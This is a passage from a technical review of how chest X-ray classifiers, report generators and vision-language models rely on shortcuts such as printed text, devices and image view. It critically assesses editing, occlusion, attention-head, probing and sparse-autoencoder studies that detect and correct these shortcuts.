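The user can restrict the search to a chosen region. On a chest X-ray, this could be the corner with the text, to test whether a change there is enough to alter the diagnosis. But the method isn't designed to produce realistic images, so a classifier may react to a strange grey patch that would never appear in a hospital image, just as it may react to a mask. The method has not been shown to remove a named feature, and the experiments did not include chest X-rays.

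### Training on edited images

Image editing can also help repair a classifier. If the training data include the same chest with and without a feature, and the label stays the same, the feature becomes less predictive of the label.

The RoentMod team trained a network on 65,315 real NIH images and 136,000 generated ones. The generated images came in sets, each containing one normal X-ray and versions of it with different findings added. The editor often added unrequested findings, so the researchers labelled each of these with the rate at which their readers had seen it, rather than as absent. The table compares this network's AUCs with those of a published network of the same design trained only on real NIH images.

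| Finding | NIH, real only | NIH, with edited | MIMIC-CXR, real only | MIMIC-CXR, with edited | PadChest, real only | PadChest, with edited | CheXpert, real only | CheXpert, with edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Edema | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.77 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
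| Pneumonia | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Hernia | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.91 | (no label) | (no label) |
| Lung mass | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The AUC rose in 21 of the 23 comparisons, most for edema and hernia, which are rare in the NIH images. It is less clear whether losing a shortcut caused the gains. RoentGen was trained on MIMIC-CXR, so its images added information from a second hospital, and they also supplied many more examples of rare findings. Training on the same number of generated images that did not come in families would show how much the pairing contributed. In the editing test, adding one finding raised the new network's other scores much less. However, the network now tended to underestimate a second finding, probably because each edited image was made to show only one.

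*MaskMedPaint* (2024) uses inpainting for a similar purpose. It keeps the region that matters for the diagnosis and has a diffusion model repaint the surroundings to resemble images from the hospital where the classifier will be used. This could remove corner text from the training images, but exposure and other clues inside the kept region would remain.

Fathi and colleagues retrained their classifiers with images edited to change the disease but keep the shortcut. In the dot experiment, adding 200 such images raised accuracy from 8% to 53% for healthy patients with a dot, but only from 2% to 12% for patients with effusion and no dot. With real support devices, adding 600 edited images changed accuracy in the corresponding groups by about one percentage point. The method helped least with the realistic shortcut, although the ordinary classifier was also much less biased there, with accuracies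 of 75% and 85% in those groups.

Xing and colleagues provide the best-controlled evidence. They doubled each biased training set in one of three ways: by repeating images with rare combinations of view and effusion, by adding randomly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies, or by adding copies with the view switched. They then measured how often switching the view changed the classifier's answer. They made the test images with a different version of RadCF from the one used for training, so a classifier could not do well just by learning the quirks of one editor.

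| Effusion cases assigned the PA view | No remedy | Rare combinations repeated | Random changes | View switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 21% | 9% | 9% |
| 75% | 25% | 31% | 26% | 10% |
| 95% | 59% | 47% | 66% | 12% |

Only the view-switched copies kept the rate low. Without a remedy, the rate was 59%, higher than the 47% in the first experiment, and it varied widely between training runs. But the gap between 59% and 12% is too large for this to matter much.

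The improvement on real images was small. When the link between view and effusion was strongest, the AUC was 0.70 without a remedy, 0.71 with view-switched copies and 0.73 with repeated rare combinations. A classifier can therefore stop relying on the view without becoming much better at detecting effusions. The training set at this level had only 31 AP images with an effusion, and switching the view of other images may not provide the variety that real patients would have.

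## Models that write reports: tracing a finding to a part of the image

The classifiers in the earlier experiments return a score for each finding, and an edit matters if it changes the score. Many newer systems instead write a report, which might include that the heart is enlarged and that a breathing tube is in place. A doctor would want to know which part of the image led the model to write each phrase, though for some phrases there may be no such part.

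### From a score to a sentence

A report generator writes one word at a time. It assigns a report with the words w₁ to wₙ the probability

p(w₁, …, wₙ | x) = p(w₁ | x) · p(w₂ | w₁, x) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, x)

where x is the image. Because each word depends on the image and on the words before it, a printed mark can lead to a finding by two routes. The model may link the word "PORTABLE" directly to edema. Or it may detect a bedside image, open the report by calling it portable, and then write "edema" because training reports with that opening often mentioned it.

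*Cyclic Vision-Language Manipulator* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a generated report that begins with "semi-upright portable radiograph" and then lists a breathing tube, a stomach tube and a dialysis catheter. The generator could have recognised the bedside image from the tubes, the patient's posture or printed text. Another report from the same generator describes the outline of the heart as mostly unchanged since a recent imaging study. The generator receives only the current X-ray, which cannot support that comparison, so the phrase must come from common wording in the training reports.

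Reports are also a coarser measure than scores. A report either states a finding or does not, so an edit may considerably weaken the model's evidence for edema without changing the text.

### Deleting a finding and redrawing the X-ray

Fang and colleagues' method, CVLM, looks for the image features behind a finding in a generated report. They applied it to R2Gen and R2GenCMN, two generators from 2020 and 2022 that were trained on MIMIC-CXR. It works as follows:

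1. Run the report generator on its own training images. A labelling network, CheXbert, reduces each generated report to a list drawn from 13 findings.
2. Train a diffusion model to redraw each X-ray from its list.
3. For a new X-ray, generate a report, reduce it to a list, and work out the noise from which the diffusion model would reproduce the X-ray.
4. Delete one finding, such as cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), from the list and redraw the image from the same noise.
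5. Give the redrawn image to the report generator. The edit succeeds if the new report leaves the finding out.
6. Subtract one image from the other and draw frames around the largest differences.

The first step uses generated reports to capture what the generator associates with cardiomegaly, even if a radiologist would disagree. In one case from Fang and colleagues, the generator had listed cardiomegaly but the radiologist had not, and a diffusion model trained on radiologists' reports instead drew the heart larger than it really was. Deleting the word "cardiomegaly" then shrank a heart that the diffusion model had enlarged, so the change explained nothing about the original image.

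They measured success on 569 deletions from 400 images:

| Training of the diffusion model | Success with R2GenCMN | Success with R2Gen |
|---|---|---|
| On radiologists' reports | 65.5% | 70.3% |
| On the generator's own reports | 69.0% | 71.2% |
| On the generator's own reports, about three times as long | 59.5% | 66.5% |

Using the generator's own reports produced about 20 more successful deletions for R2GenCMN but only five more for R2Gen. The settings had a larger effect. With R2GenCMN, the success rate was 69.0% when the diffusion model redrew an image in 50 steps, and between 59% and 66% for the other step counts tried.

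A success rate of 70% is hard to judge without knowing how many findings would disappear if the diffusion model redrew the image with nothing deleted. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments, redrawing alone lowered classifiers' scores. If a finding stays in the report after the edit, the generator may be relying on something that the diffusion model cannot remove, such as small lettering or a habit of wording. Fang and colleagues use only the successful edits to locate features, so their explanation leaves out these cases.

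The two generators' similar success rates show that the editor works about equally well with both, not that both are equally reliable. Comparing their frames on the same X-ray is more informative. In one example, the edits pointed to the same areas for the enlarged heart and the support devices, so the two generators seemed to agree for the same reasons. One of them also reported atelectasis, which Fang and colleagues count as an error caused by collapsed segments of lung. But atelectasis means collapsed lung, so the generator may have been right and the radiologist's report incomplete.

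### Why the frames would rarely show printed text

Fang and colleagues discuss no examples in which a finding is traced to printed text, a mask or a sign of intensive care. This is weak evidence that the generators don't use such clues, because the method would tend to miss them even if they did.

For cardiomegaly, the last step discards every frame outside the heart. Suppose a generator inferred an enlarged heart from the word "PORTABLE", and the edit erased the word and slightly shrank the heart. The new report would omit cardiomegaly and the edit would count as a success, but the only frame left would be around the heart.

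For other findings, the program cleans up the difference map in ways that can remove small text. It removes shapes narrower than about 5 to 9 pixels, which may include the strokes of letters, and then drops any area that makes up less than 5% of the total changed area. If an edit changed 30,000 pixels, or 11% of a 512 by 512 image, the limit would be 1,500 pixels, so a word that filled an 80 by 16 pixel box (1,280 pixels) would disappear from the map.

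The way Fang and colleagues judge explanations has a similar weakness. They prefer their frames to the generator's attention maps, which show how strongly it weights each part of the image while writing a word. One reason is that the maps for edema, consolidation and lung opacity highlighted the wrong anatomy. But if a generator inferred edema from a corner label, a correct explanation would highlight the corner, and this standard would count it as a mistake. The maps may well be unreliable even so.

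Like other diffusion editors, CVLM may also change features that merely accompany a finding. If deleting "edema" clears the lungs and also removes a tube, researchers could copy each change into the original X-ray separately and run the report generator on each version to see which change removes the finding from the report.

"Portable" is also not among the 13 findings, so CVLM cannot delete that word to show what made the generator write it. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the method is limited to CheXbert's list and plan to extend it to more words.

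### Hiding the evidence for a finding

A simpler test is to cover the evidence for a finding and check whether the finding still appears in the report. *SHOVIR* (Ruffini, Salmé and colleagues, 2026) did this with eight recent models, using images from MIMIC-CXR and PadChest in which boxes mark where each finding is. It distinguishes two failures. In a direct shortcut, the finding remains in the report after its evidence is hidden. In a contextual shortcut, covering other diseases in the image makes the model worse at detecting a finding that is still fully visible.

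Both problems varied substantially between models and between the two datasets. The models whose reports scored highest on the usual measures were not always the best at basing findings on the marked areas. Those measures compare a generated report's wording or list of findings with the radiologist's, so a correct guess scores as high as a finding detected in the lungs.

A contextual shortcut can be reasonable, since fluid around the lung makes edema more likely. Hiding part of an image needs a control, as other edits do.

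*Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026) tests yes-or-no questions rather than reports. It put 2,548 questions to eight systems with public weights. Two received only the question, and one, an image classifier built on a network called RAD-DINO, received only the image. In 452 cases, radiologists had marked the evidence with a box. The experimenters blacked out the box and, as a control, blacked out an equal area either in the farthest corner or at a matched position, usually the mirror-image spot on the other side of the chest. The table gives the share of each system's correct answers that changed after these edits and after swaps with another patient's X-ray.

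| System | New patient, same label | New patient, opposite label | Marked area hidden | Corner hidden | Matched area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 22% | 54% | 30% | 3% | 10% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26% | 48% | 18% | 10% | 14% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 24% | 54% | 34% | 6% | 15% |
| RAD-DINO classifier | 18% | 60% | 6% | 1% | 3% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 14% | 15% | (too few cases) | (too few cases) | (too few cases) |
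| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes to every question, so changing the image had no effect on its answers. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed its answers about as often when the new patient had the same label as when the label was different. The other four models used the image, but about half of their correct answers stayed the same when the opposite answer was correct for the new X-ray.

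Accuracy alone would have hidden much of this. MedGemma-27B-text, one of the systems given no image, answered 55.3% of all the questions correctly, more than LLaVA-Med-7B or Mistral-Small-4-119B. It scored 91.8% on the 452 marked cases because the finding was present in all of them and it nearly always answered yes. On a set with a more even mix of answers, it did no better than chance.

The choice of control makes a large difference. Hiding the marked area changed Qwen3-VL-32B's answers about 8 percentage points more often than hiding a corner, but only 4 points more often than hiding the matched area. Corners contain little anatomy, so covering one is a lenient comparison. The matched area is a mirrored patch, which may be too strict a control for diseases that affect both lungs because it can cover real evidence.

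### When a finding survives its evidence

A model that still reports a finding after the marked area is hidden is not necessarily using a shortcut. In the same study, two radiologists answered questions about 100 X-rays with the marked area covered, and they changed only 38% and 13% of their correct answers. They had been told to judge from the rest of the image, which often contained enough information. One radiologist who rated a sample of 120 boxes thought that only 58 covered the main location of the finding, and another thought that only 47 did. In 176 of the 452 cases, other boxes for the same finding also remained visible. Some of SHOVIR's direct shortcuts could therefore be responses to real signs of disease outside the box.

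The swaps provide some evidence on whether these systems use the X-ray's view. The replacement X-rays were chosen only by their label for one finding, so they could differ from the original in view, tubes and everything else. For the four systems that used the image, the share of answers that changed was 23 to 42 percentage points higher with the opposite-label swap than with the same-label swap. On the 680 questions where both replacements had the same view as the original, the difference was 16 to 34 points. The systems may have been using the view a little, although the smaller set also contained different questions. Most of the effect remained, so the view cannot be the main explanation.

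Hiding the marked area also changed fewer answers on AP images than on PA images. The gap was largest for Gemma-4-26B, with 21% of answers changing on AP images and 72% on PA images, and was statistically significant only for that system. Other clues to disease in bedside images could explain the gap, but so could the different mix of findings in the two groups, which the researchers did not adjust for. Enlarged hearts, for which Gemma-4-26B's answers depended heavily on the marked area, made up 30% of the PA cases and 20% of the AP cases.

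### Combining hiding with editing

Suppose that four report generators all write "pneumonia" for the same portable X-ray, for different reasons. Ideal edits, which disturb nothing else, would have these effects:

| What leads the generator to write "pneumonia" | Diseased area hidden | "PORTABLE" erased | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diseased area | Drops it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| The printed word | Keeps it | Drops it | Drops it |
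| Either one is enough | Keeps it | Keeps it | Drops it |
| Neither, because it writes "pneumonia" for most patients | Keeps it | Keeps it | Keeps it |

Identifying the shortcut takes all three edits. Hiding the diseased area distinguishes the first generator from the rest but cannot show what the others use. A CVLM edit that clears the lung and also removes the lettering corresponds to the last column, which distinguishes only the fourth generator from the rest.

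Neither kind of edit works this cleanly in practice. Hiding the evidence requires a box around it but no image generator. Editing can produce a more natural image and can remove a specific suspected shortcut, but only after someone has identified what to remove.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) systematically screened 7,706 multiple-choice questions about medical images for possible clues to the answer, including printed text, added arrows, medical devices and traces of how an image was taken. They found 65 high-risk cases in which visible text could reveal the answer or narrow it down. They treat these as flaws in the questions, not as proof that models use the text, but they did test whether models used one clue in the wording, conspicuously long correct options. When they rewrote 306 questions to remove this clue, models' average accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points.

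For arrows and similar marks, Wang and colleagues edited a small part of each image and pasted it back into the original. The same method would suit a printed ward name. A report generator could then write one report for the original image and one for the edited image. Since a single report either states a finding or doesn't, researchers would need to compare reports across many images, or compare the probability the model gives the word "edema" at the relevant point in the text.

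That probability could also be used to test whether the report's opening words influence the finding. Researchers could keep the image fixed, supply the opening words themselves, and compare the probability of "edema" after "portable radiograph" with its probability after "upright radiograph". If the first were much higher, the opening words would be influencing the finding. Erasing the printed word from the image would then help only if the model stopped describing the image as portable, and it might continue to do so because of the tubes and the patient's posture.

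## Looking inside the network for parts that respond to text

Editing an X-ray can show that a mark changes a network's output, but not which parts of the network respond to the mark. Several teams have looked for those parts directly. Finding them might let researchers switch them off, or check a network for shortcuts before a hospital uses it. However, a part that responds to printed text may have no influence on the diagnosis.

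### Four tools

An attention head combines information from the patches of an image, using weights that add up to 1. Ablation means switching a component off, usually by setting its output to zero, and measuring what changes. A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal numbers to test whether they contain a particular piece of information. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of a few features from a list of thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something a person can name, such as a tube or a word.

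Ablation can test whether a network uses a component. Probes and sparse autoencoders mainly show what is decodable.

### A head that favours the corner

In October 2026, Muhumuza and Kalenzi searched all 144 attention heads of ViT-Base/16, a common vision transformer that uses 196 patches per image. For each head, they measured how widely the attention was spread, using the entropy

H = −Σ a_i · log a_i

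where a_i is the weight on patch i. An even spread over all the patches gives 5.28, and lower values mean a narrower focus. Three heads scored below 3. One of them, which they call L8H10, scored 2.88, equivalent to an even spread over about 18 patches. It put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch, while no other head put more than 12.4% on one.

That patch was in the top-left corner, where the image had the text "D CLINO", probably Italian shorthand for "right, lying down". The 34.6% comes from the first X-ray they examined, so the ranking of the heads may depend on that one image.

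They then ran 200 X-rays from a public COVID-19 collection through the network. For each image, they divided the head's average weight on the nine top-left patches by its average weight on the 36 central patches, which they treated as the lungs. They counted an image as affected if the ratio was above 2, and 123 of the 200 met this threshold. In those 123 images, the nine corner patches together received only about 15% of the head's attention on average, so the ratios are high partly because the centre received so little.

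The ratio averaged 57.5 in the affected images and 0.77 in the others. Muhumuza and Kalenzi report this difference as highly significant, but they had used the same ratio to sort the images, so the groups were bound to differ on it. They also report that any cut-off between 2 and 10 would have produced the same groups, which is better evidence for two distinct kinds of image.

That still doesn't show that text separates the groups, and the paper doesn't report how many images had text in the corner. The affected images had more contrast there, but their edge density did not differ significantly (p = 0.622). This is odd if letters caused the extra contrast, because letters have many edges. A shoulder against a dark background, or the border of the X-ray beam, could also produce a high-contrast corner.

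### Covering the corner and repairing it

To test whether the text attracted the head, Muhumuza and Kalenzi first replaced the top-left 56 by 56 pixels with a flat grey square. Attention to the centre rose 7.8-fold, but attention to the corner also rose. They concluded that the edge of the square was itself attracting the head, which is another way a mask can leave a trace.

They then inpainted the same area with the Telea algorithm. This time attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images, and attention to the centre rose in 140. Central attention rose 1.52-fold on average in the affected images and stayed about the same (0.99-fold) in the others.

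The inpainting result is the strongest evidence that something in the corner attracts the head's attention. But the 1.52-fold rise in central attention may not all have come from removing the text. Images counted as affected only if they had little central attention compared with the corner, so almost any disturbance might have raised it. Inpainting an equal area in another corner would have shown how much of the rise came from the text. The inpainting also removed everything else in the corner, including any shoulder or beam edge.

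Another possible explanation, unrelated to text, is that vision transformers often give very high attention to a few patches in the background or near the image border. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) suggests that these patches help stabilise the distribution of attention. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found unusual patches like these in both small and large networks. In one large network, these patches were about 2.5 times as likely as others to lie in areas with little visual information.

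A flat grey square contains almost no information, so this explanation also fits the extra attention the square attracted. It fits less well with the higher contrast of the affected corners and the effect of inpainting. L8H10 may respond to contrast near the border whether or not it comes from letters.

### Other networks and further training

The corner preference also appeared in 79% of 200 images from ChestX-ray14. Muhumuza and Kalenzi then repeated the search in two other transformers, using the original 200 X-rays. The head they selected in DeiT-Base favoured the corner in 88% of the images, and the one in ViT-Large/16 did so in 80%. The preference is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network or dataset. But the search was designed to find the most extreme head in each network, and Muhumuza and Kalenzi report inpainting results only for the original network and images.

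The original network was trained on ordinary photographs and never on X-rays, so the link between corner text and disease cannot explain why L8H10 developed. Networks trained on photographs can learn to respond to printed marks for other reasons. *DORA* (2022), a method for finding unusual components, showed that one such network's outputs for "broom" and "safe" both responded strongly to images with watermarks.

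Training on X-rays could still have turned the head into part of a shortcut, or removed its preference for the corner. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tried two kinds of further training, or fine-tuning:

| Training | Affected images | Average ratio, all images | Still affected, of the original 123 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 61.5% | 35.6 | (all) |
| Last two layers retrained on X-rays | 61.0% | 34.8 | 122 |
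| All layers retrained on X-rays | 62.5% | 29.2 | 121 |

They suggest that fine-tuning may reinforce the behaviour, because corner text helps to predict disease. The table doesn't support this. The increase from 61.5% to 62.5% amounts to two images, and the average ratio fell. The preference did survive fine-tuning, but they trained on only 200 images at a low learning rate, so the network may hardly have changed.

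### Does a disease classifier use the head?

For the ablation tests, Muhumuza and Kalenzi used two published classifiers that other developers had fine-tuned on chest X-rays. One labels each image with one of four findings or "no finding", and the other only detects pneumonia. They switched off L8H10 in both. In the first, they also switched off L8H10 together with the other two heads whose entropy was below 3. The table shows how often the predicted label changed, with p-values for the difference between the two groups of images.

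| Classifier | Heads switched off | Changed, affected images | Changed, other images | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four findings or none | 1 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| Four findings or none | 3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |
| Pneumonia only | 1 | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |

Switching off these heads changed fewer predictions in the affected images than it should have if the classifiers relied on the heads to read corner text. Muhumuza and Kalenzi infer that other parts of the network carry the same information. They argue that the three-head test rules out the alternative explanation, that the text has little influence on the diagnosis.

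We don't think these results show redundancy, because a classifier that ignores the text would give the same result whether one head or three were missing. The three-head test is also weak because the researchers chose the two extra heads for their narrow focus and did not show that either responds to text. Neither head put more than 9.4% of its attention on one patch, and both took their information from much closer patches than L8H10 did.

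The classifiers were also poorly matched to the test images. The first classifier was trained on Stanford's CheXpert images, while the test images came from the COVID-19 collection. There is no reason to expect a classifier that learned to use the word "PORTABLE" in Stanford's images to treat "D CLINO" as a sign of disease.

Redundancy is a reasonable hypothesis, since ablating a component can underestimate its importance. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when one layer of attention heads in a language model is switched off, a later layer appears to take over its function.

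Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a different account of this apparent repair. They varied the strength of a signal in language models that were judging whether statements were true, and measured the contribution of a later component r to the answer:

E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r · λ

Here λ is 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it is neutral and −1 when it is reversed. The constant own_r is the component's contribution when the signal is neutral, and γ_r measures how strongly the component responds to the signal. If γ_r is negative, the component opposes the signal even in the intact network. Ablating the signal's source also removes this opposition, so the answer changes less than expected even without any repair. Of 81 components tested, 68 had a response reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal.

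Either mechanism could hide the contribution of a text-reading head, but neither study used images, and neither shows that the X-ray classifiers' predictions depended on text. The researchers could have tested for this dependence with what they already had, by running the two classifiers on the original and inpainted images. Inpainting removes the text before the network processes the image, so redundancy inside the network cannot compensate. If the classifiers used the text, removing it should change their predictions more than an equal repair elsewhere in the image.

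The paper reports how inpainting affected attention, but not how it affected diagnoses. It nevertheless concludes that examining a network's components can find what behavioural testing cannot. But editing an image and checking whether the diagnosis changes is also a behavioural test, and swapping markers in COVID-19 images revealed reliance on a mark in this way.

### Networks in which text-reading heads matter

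Ablation does show that some networks use text. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) studied five CLIP image networks trained on photographs and their captions. When a photograph had the wrong name printed on it, the networks often identified the object by that name.

They first added text at the bottom of 10,000 photographs, so they knew where it was, and measured the share of each head's attention that fell on it. They then tried switching off the heads with the highest shares one by one, and kept a head off if this improved accuracy on photographs with misleading text. They stopped before accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by a full percentage point.

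Switching off at most 10.1% of the heads raised accuracy on photographs with misleading text by 17 to 22 percentage points. In a network for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text lowered accuracy by up to 22 points, and switching off the heads that respond to text restored up to 19 points.

So switching off heads could have had an effect in the X-ray classifiers, although none was found. But three heads may be too few, since 10.1% of a 144-head network is about 14. Hufe and colleagues also already knew that text changed the networks' answers, which nobody had shown for the two X-ray classifiers.

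Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, object that attention weights do not show what information a head takes from a patch. They therefore trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder on each head's output and looked for heads whose features responded to lettering, regardless of the object in the picture. Suppressing those heads in five CLIP networks raised average accuracy on one set of mislabelled objects from 45.6% to 82.4% and lowered average accuracy on ordinary photographs by 1 point. Applying the same method to L8H10 could show whether the head's output distinguishes letters from other high-contrast corners.

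### Probes at 17 depths in MedCLIP

A shortcut's type may affect how deep in a network it appears. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh planted shortcuts in training images and found that noise spread across the whole image affected early layers, while a small coloured square affected later ones. Pedersen and colleagues looked for the same pattern with real shortcuts in their August 2026 study of MedCLIP. They expected scanner noise to affect early layers, like the planted noise, and chest drains to affect later ones, like the square.

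MedCLIP's image network, a ResNet-50, has 16 building blocks. The researchers froze it and attached a probe to the output of each block and another to the final summary of the image, making 17. Each probe averages the numbers over the image and uses a single layer of weights to predict the disease. At each depth they calculated the probe's confidence,

C(X) = |p(X) − 0.5|

where p(X) is the predicted probability of disease. Confidence is 0 for a prediction of 50% and 0.5 for complete certainty either way.

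For pneumothorax in NIH images, confidence stayed low through the first 13 blocks and then rose, reaching 0.35 to 0.41 in patients with the disease but staying below 0.25 in the others. For pneumothorax in PadChest, it jumped at the third block in images from both scanner makers. For an enlarged heart, it rose between blocks 4 and 6 and again at block 13, but stayed fairly low. Pedersen and colleagues consider the late rise consistent with drains and the early jump consistent with scanner noise, although the "R" marker on one maker's images leaves this uncertain.

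Neither pattern is strong evidence of a shortcut. In the NIH images, the late rise occurred in pneumothorax patients with and without drains, so drains cannot fully explain it. The edge of a collapsed lung is a small, localised feature, like a tube, and a network might well detect both at the same depth. Among patients without pneumothorax, confidence was higher in those labelled as having a drain. This is the clearest hint of a drain effect, but the drain labels were unreliable.

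The probe's high confidence on healthy PadChest patients may simply reflect how rare pneumothorax was in the training data. Only about 0.4% of the training images showed one, so a probe that learned only this rate would predict 0.4% for everyone, with a confidence of 0.496, without using any information about the scanner.

The probes' probabilities were also poorly calibrated, meaning they did not match how often the disease was present. They were generally overconfident, and the mismatch was worst where there were few positive cases. The shortage of cases could explain this as easily as a shortcut could.

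Probes trained to predict the drain or the scanner maker, instead of the disease, would show more directly where that information becomes decodable.

### Sorting features into disease and shortcut

The methods above start from a suspected clue or an unusual component. A sparse autoencoder can list many features at once, including some that nobody thought to look for. If x is the list of numbers inside the network, the autoencoder calculates

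z = σ(W₁x + b₁) and x̄ = W₂z + b₂

where z is a much longer list with few non-zero entries, x̄ is the reconstruction of x, and σ is a function that sets many entries to zero. Training adjusts the weights W and the constants b to make x̄ as close to x as possible. Each entry of z is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the images in which it is largest.

Fel, Kowal and colleagues applied this to pneumothorax in CheXpert in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (November 2026). They chose 1,152 training images, half showing both a pneumothorax and a chest drain and half showing neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. Their classifier was a single layer of weights on top of RAD-DINO, a network trained on X-rays, whose own weights they left unchanged.

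They sorted the features in three steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO's output, allowing 64 to be active at a time.
2. Keep the 120 features that best separate the images with pneumothorax from those without.
3. Show a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the five X-rays in which each feature is strongest, with the active areas highlighted. Ask it to describe the feature and score it from 0 (evidence of pneumothorax) to 10 (a spurious cue).

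The instructions listed the edge of the collapsed lung and areas without lung markings as evidence of disease, and medical devices, image borders, printed text and signs of how the image was taken as spurious cues. The model gave 38 of the 120 features a score of 8 or more. It described one feature, which scored 9, as the top border of the image with printed "portable" or "upright" text and side markers. Other features corresponded to chest drains, heart-monitor leads and the black strip at the bottom of the image.

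A second version of the instructions told the model that drains were the problem and asked how specifically each feature marked a tube or line. This produced a list of 24 features, 18 of which were also among the 38.

Fel and colleagues used each list to steer the classifier's training. They compared images in which the listed features were strong with images in which they were weak, and took the average difference between RAD-DINO's outputs as a direction v. In the simplest version, they then added a penalty to the classifier's usual loss:

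λ · (w · v)²

where w is the classifier's weights and λ sets the strength of the penalty. It is zero when moving along v has no effect on the score. The spurious cue can therefore remain decodable in RAD-DINO's output while the classifier learns not to use it. The best results came from penalising several directions at once, since drains vary in position and shape.

They judged each classifier by its accuracy in the worst of four groups, defined by whether patients had a pneumothorax and whether they had a drain. Ordinary training gave 33.3%, and training on data balanced across the four groups gave 56.0%. With directions from either list, several versions of the penalty reached at least 56.0%.

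These results show that a language model can pick out useful shortcut features with little human help, but the repaired classifier was still poor, since random guessing would be right about 50% of the time in each group. Each group had only 25 test patients, so small differences from 56.0% mean little. The method also used some drain labels, both to balance the 600 images from which the researchers calculated v and to choose the settings.

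The experiment provides little evidence about the printed text. The text feature was on the list of 38, but the list of tubes and lines worked about as well without it. The test groups differed in whether patients had drains, so a classifier that relied on the word "PORTABLE" would not necessarily have done badly in any of them. The text feature may have been among the 120 only because patients with drains are often imaged in bed.

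*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a similar search that also found devices. When a model was asked to separate normal from abnormal CheXpert images, one of the highest-ranked concepts was "wiring", which was strongest in images with pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

Deleting such a feature from inside a network is harder than finding it. Fel and colleagues used an erasure method called LEACE on a middle layer of a network, using bird photographs in which the background always matched the type of bird. Afterwards, a linear probe could barely detect the background at that layer, with an AUC of 0.59. But a more flexible probe still detected it with an AUC above 0.98, and a linear probe could detect it again two layers later. Failing to find "PORTABLE" with a linear probe therefore doesn't prove that the information is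 gone.

A direct test for X-rays would be to penalise only the text feature, then compare the classifier's scores before and after erasing the word from the image. If the penalty worked, erasing the word would change the scores less than in a classifier trained without the penalty.
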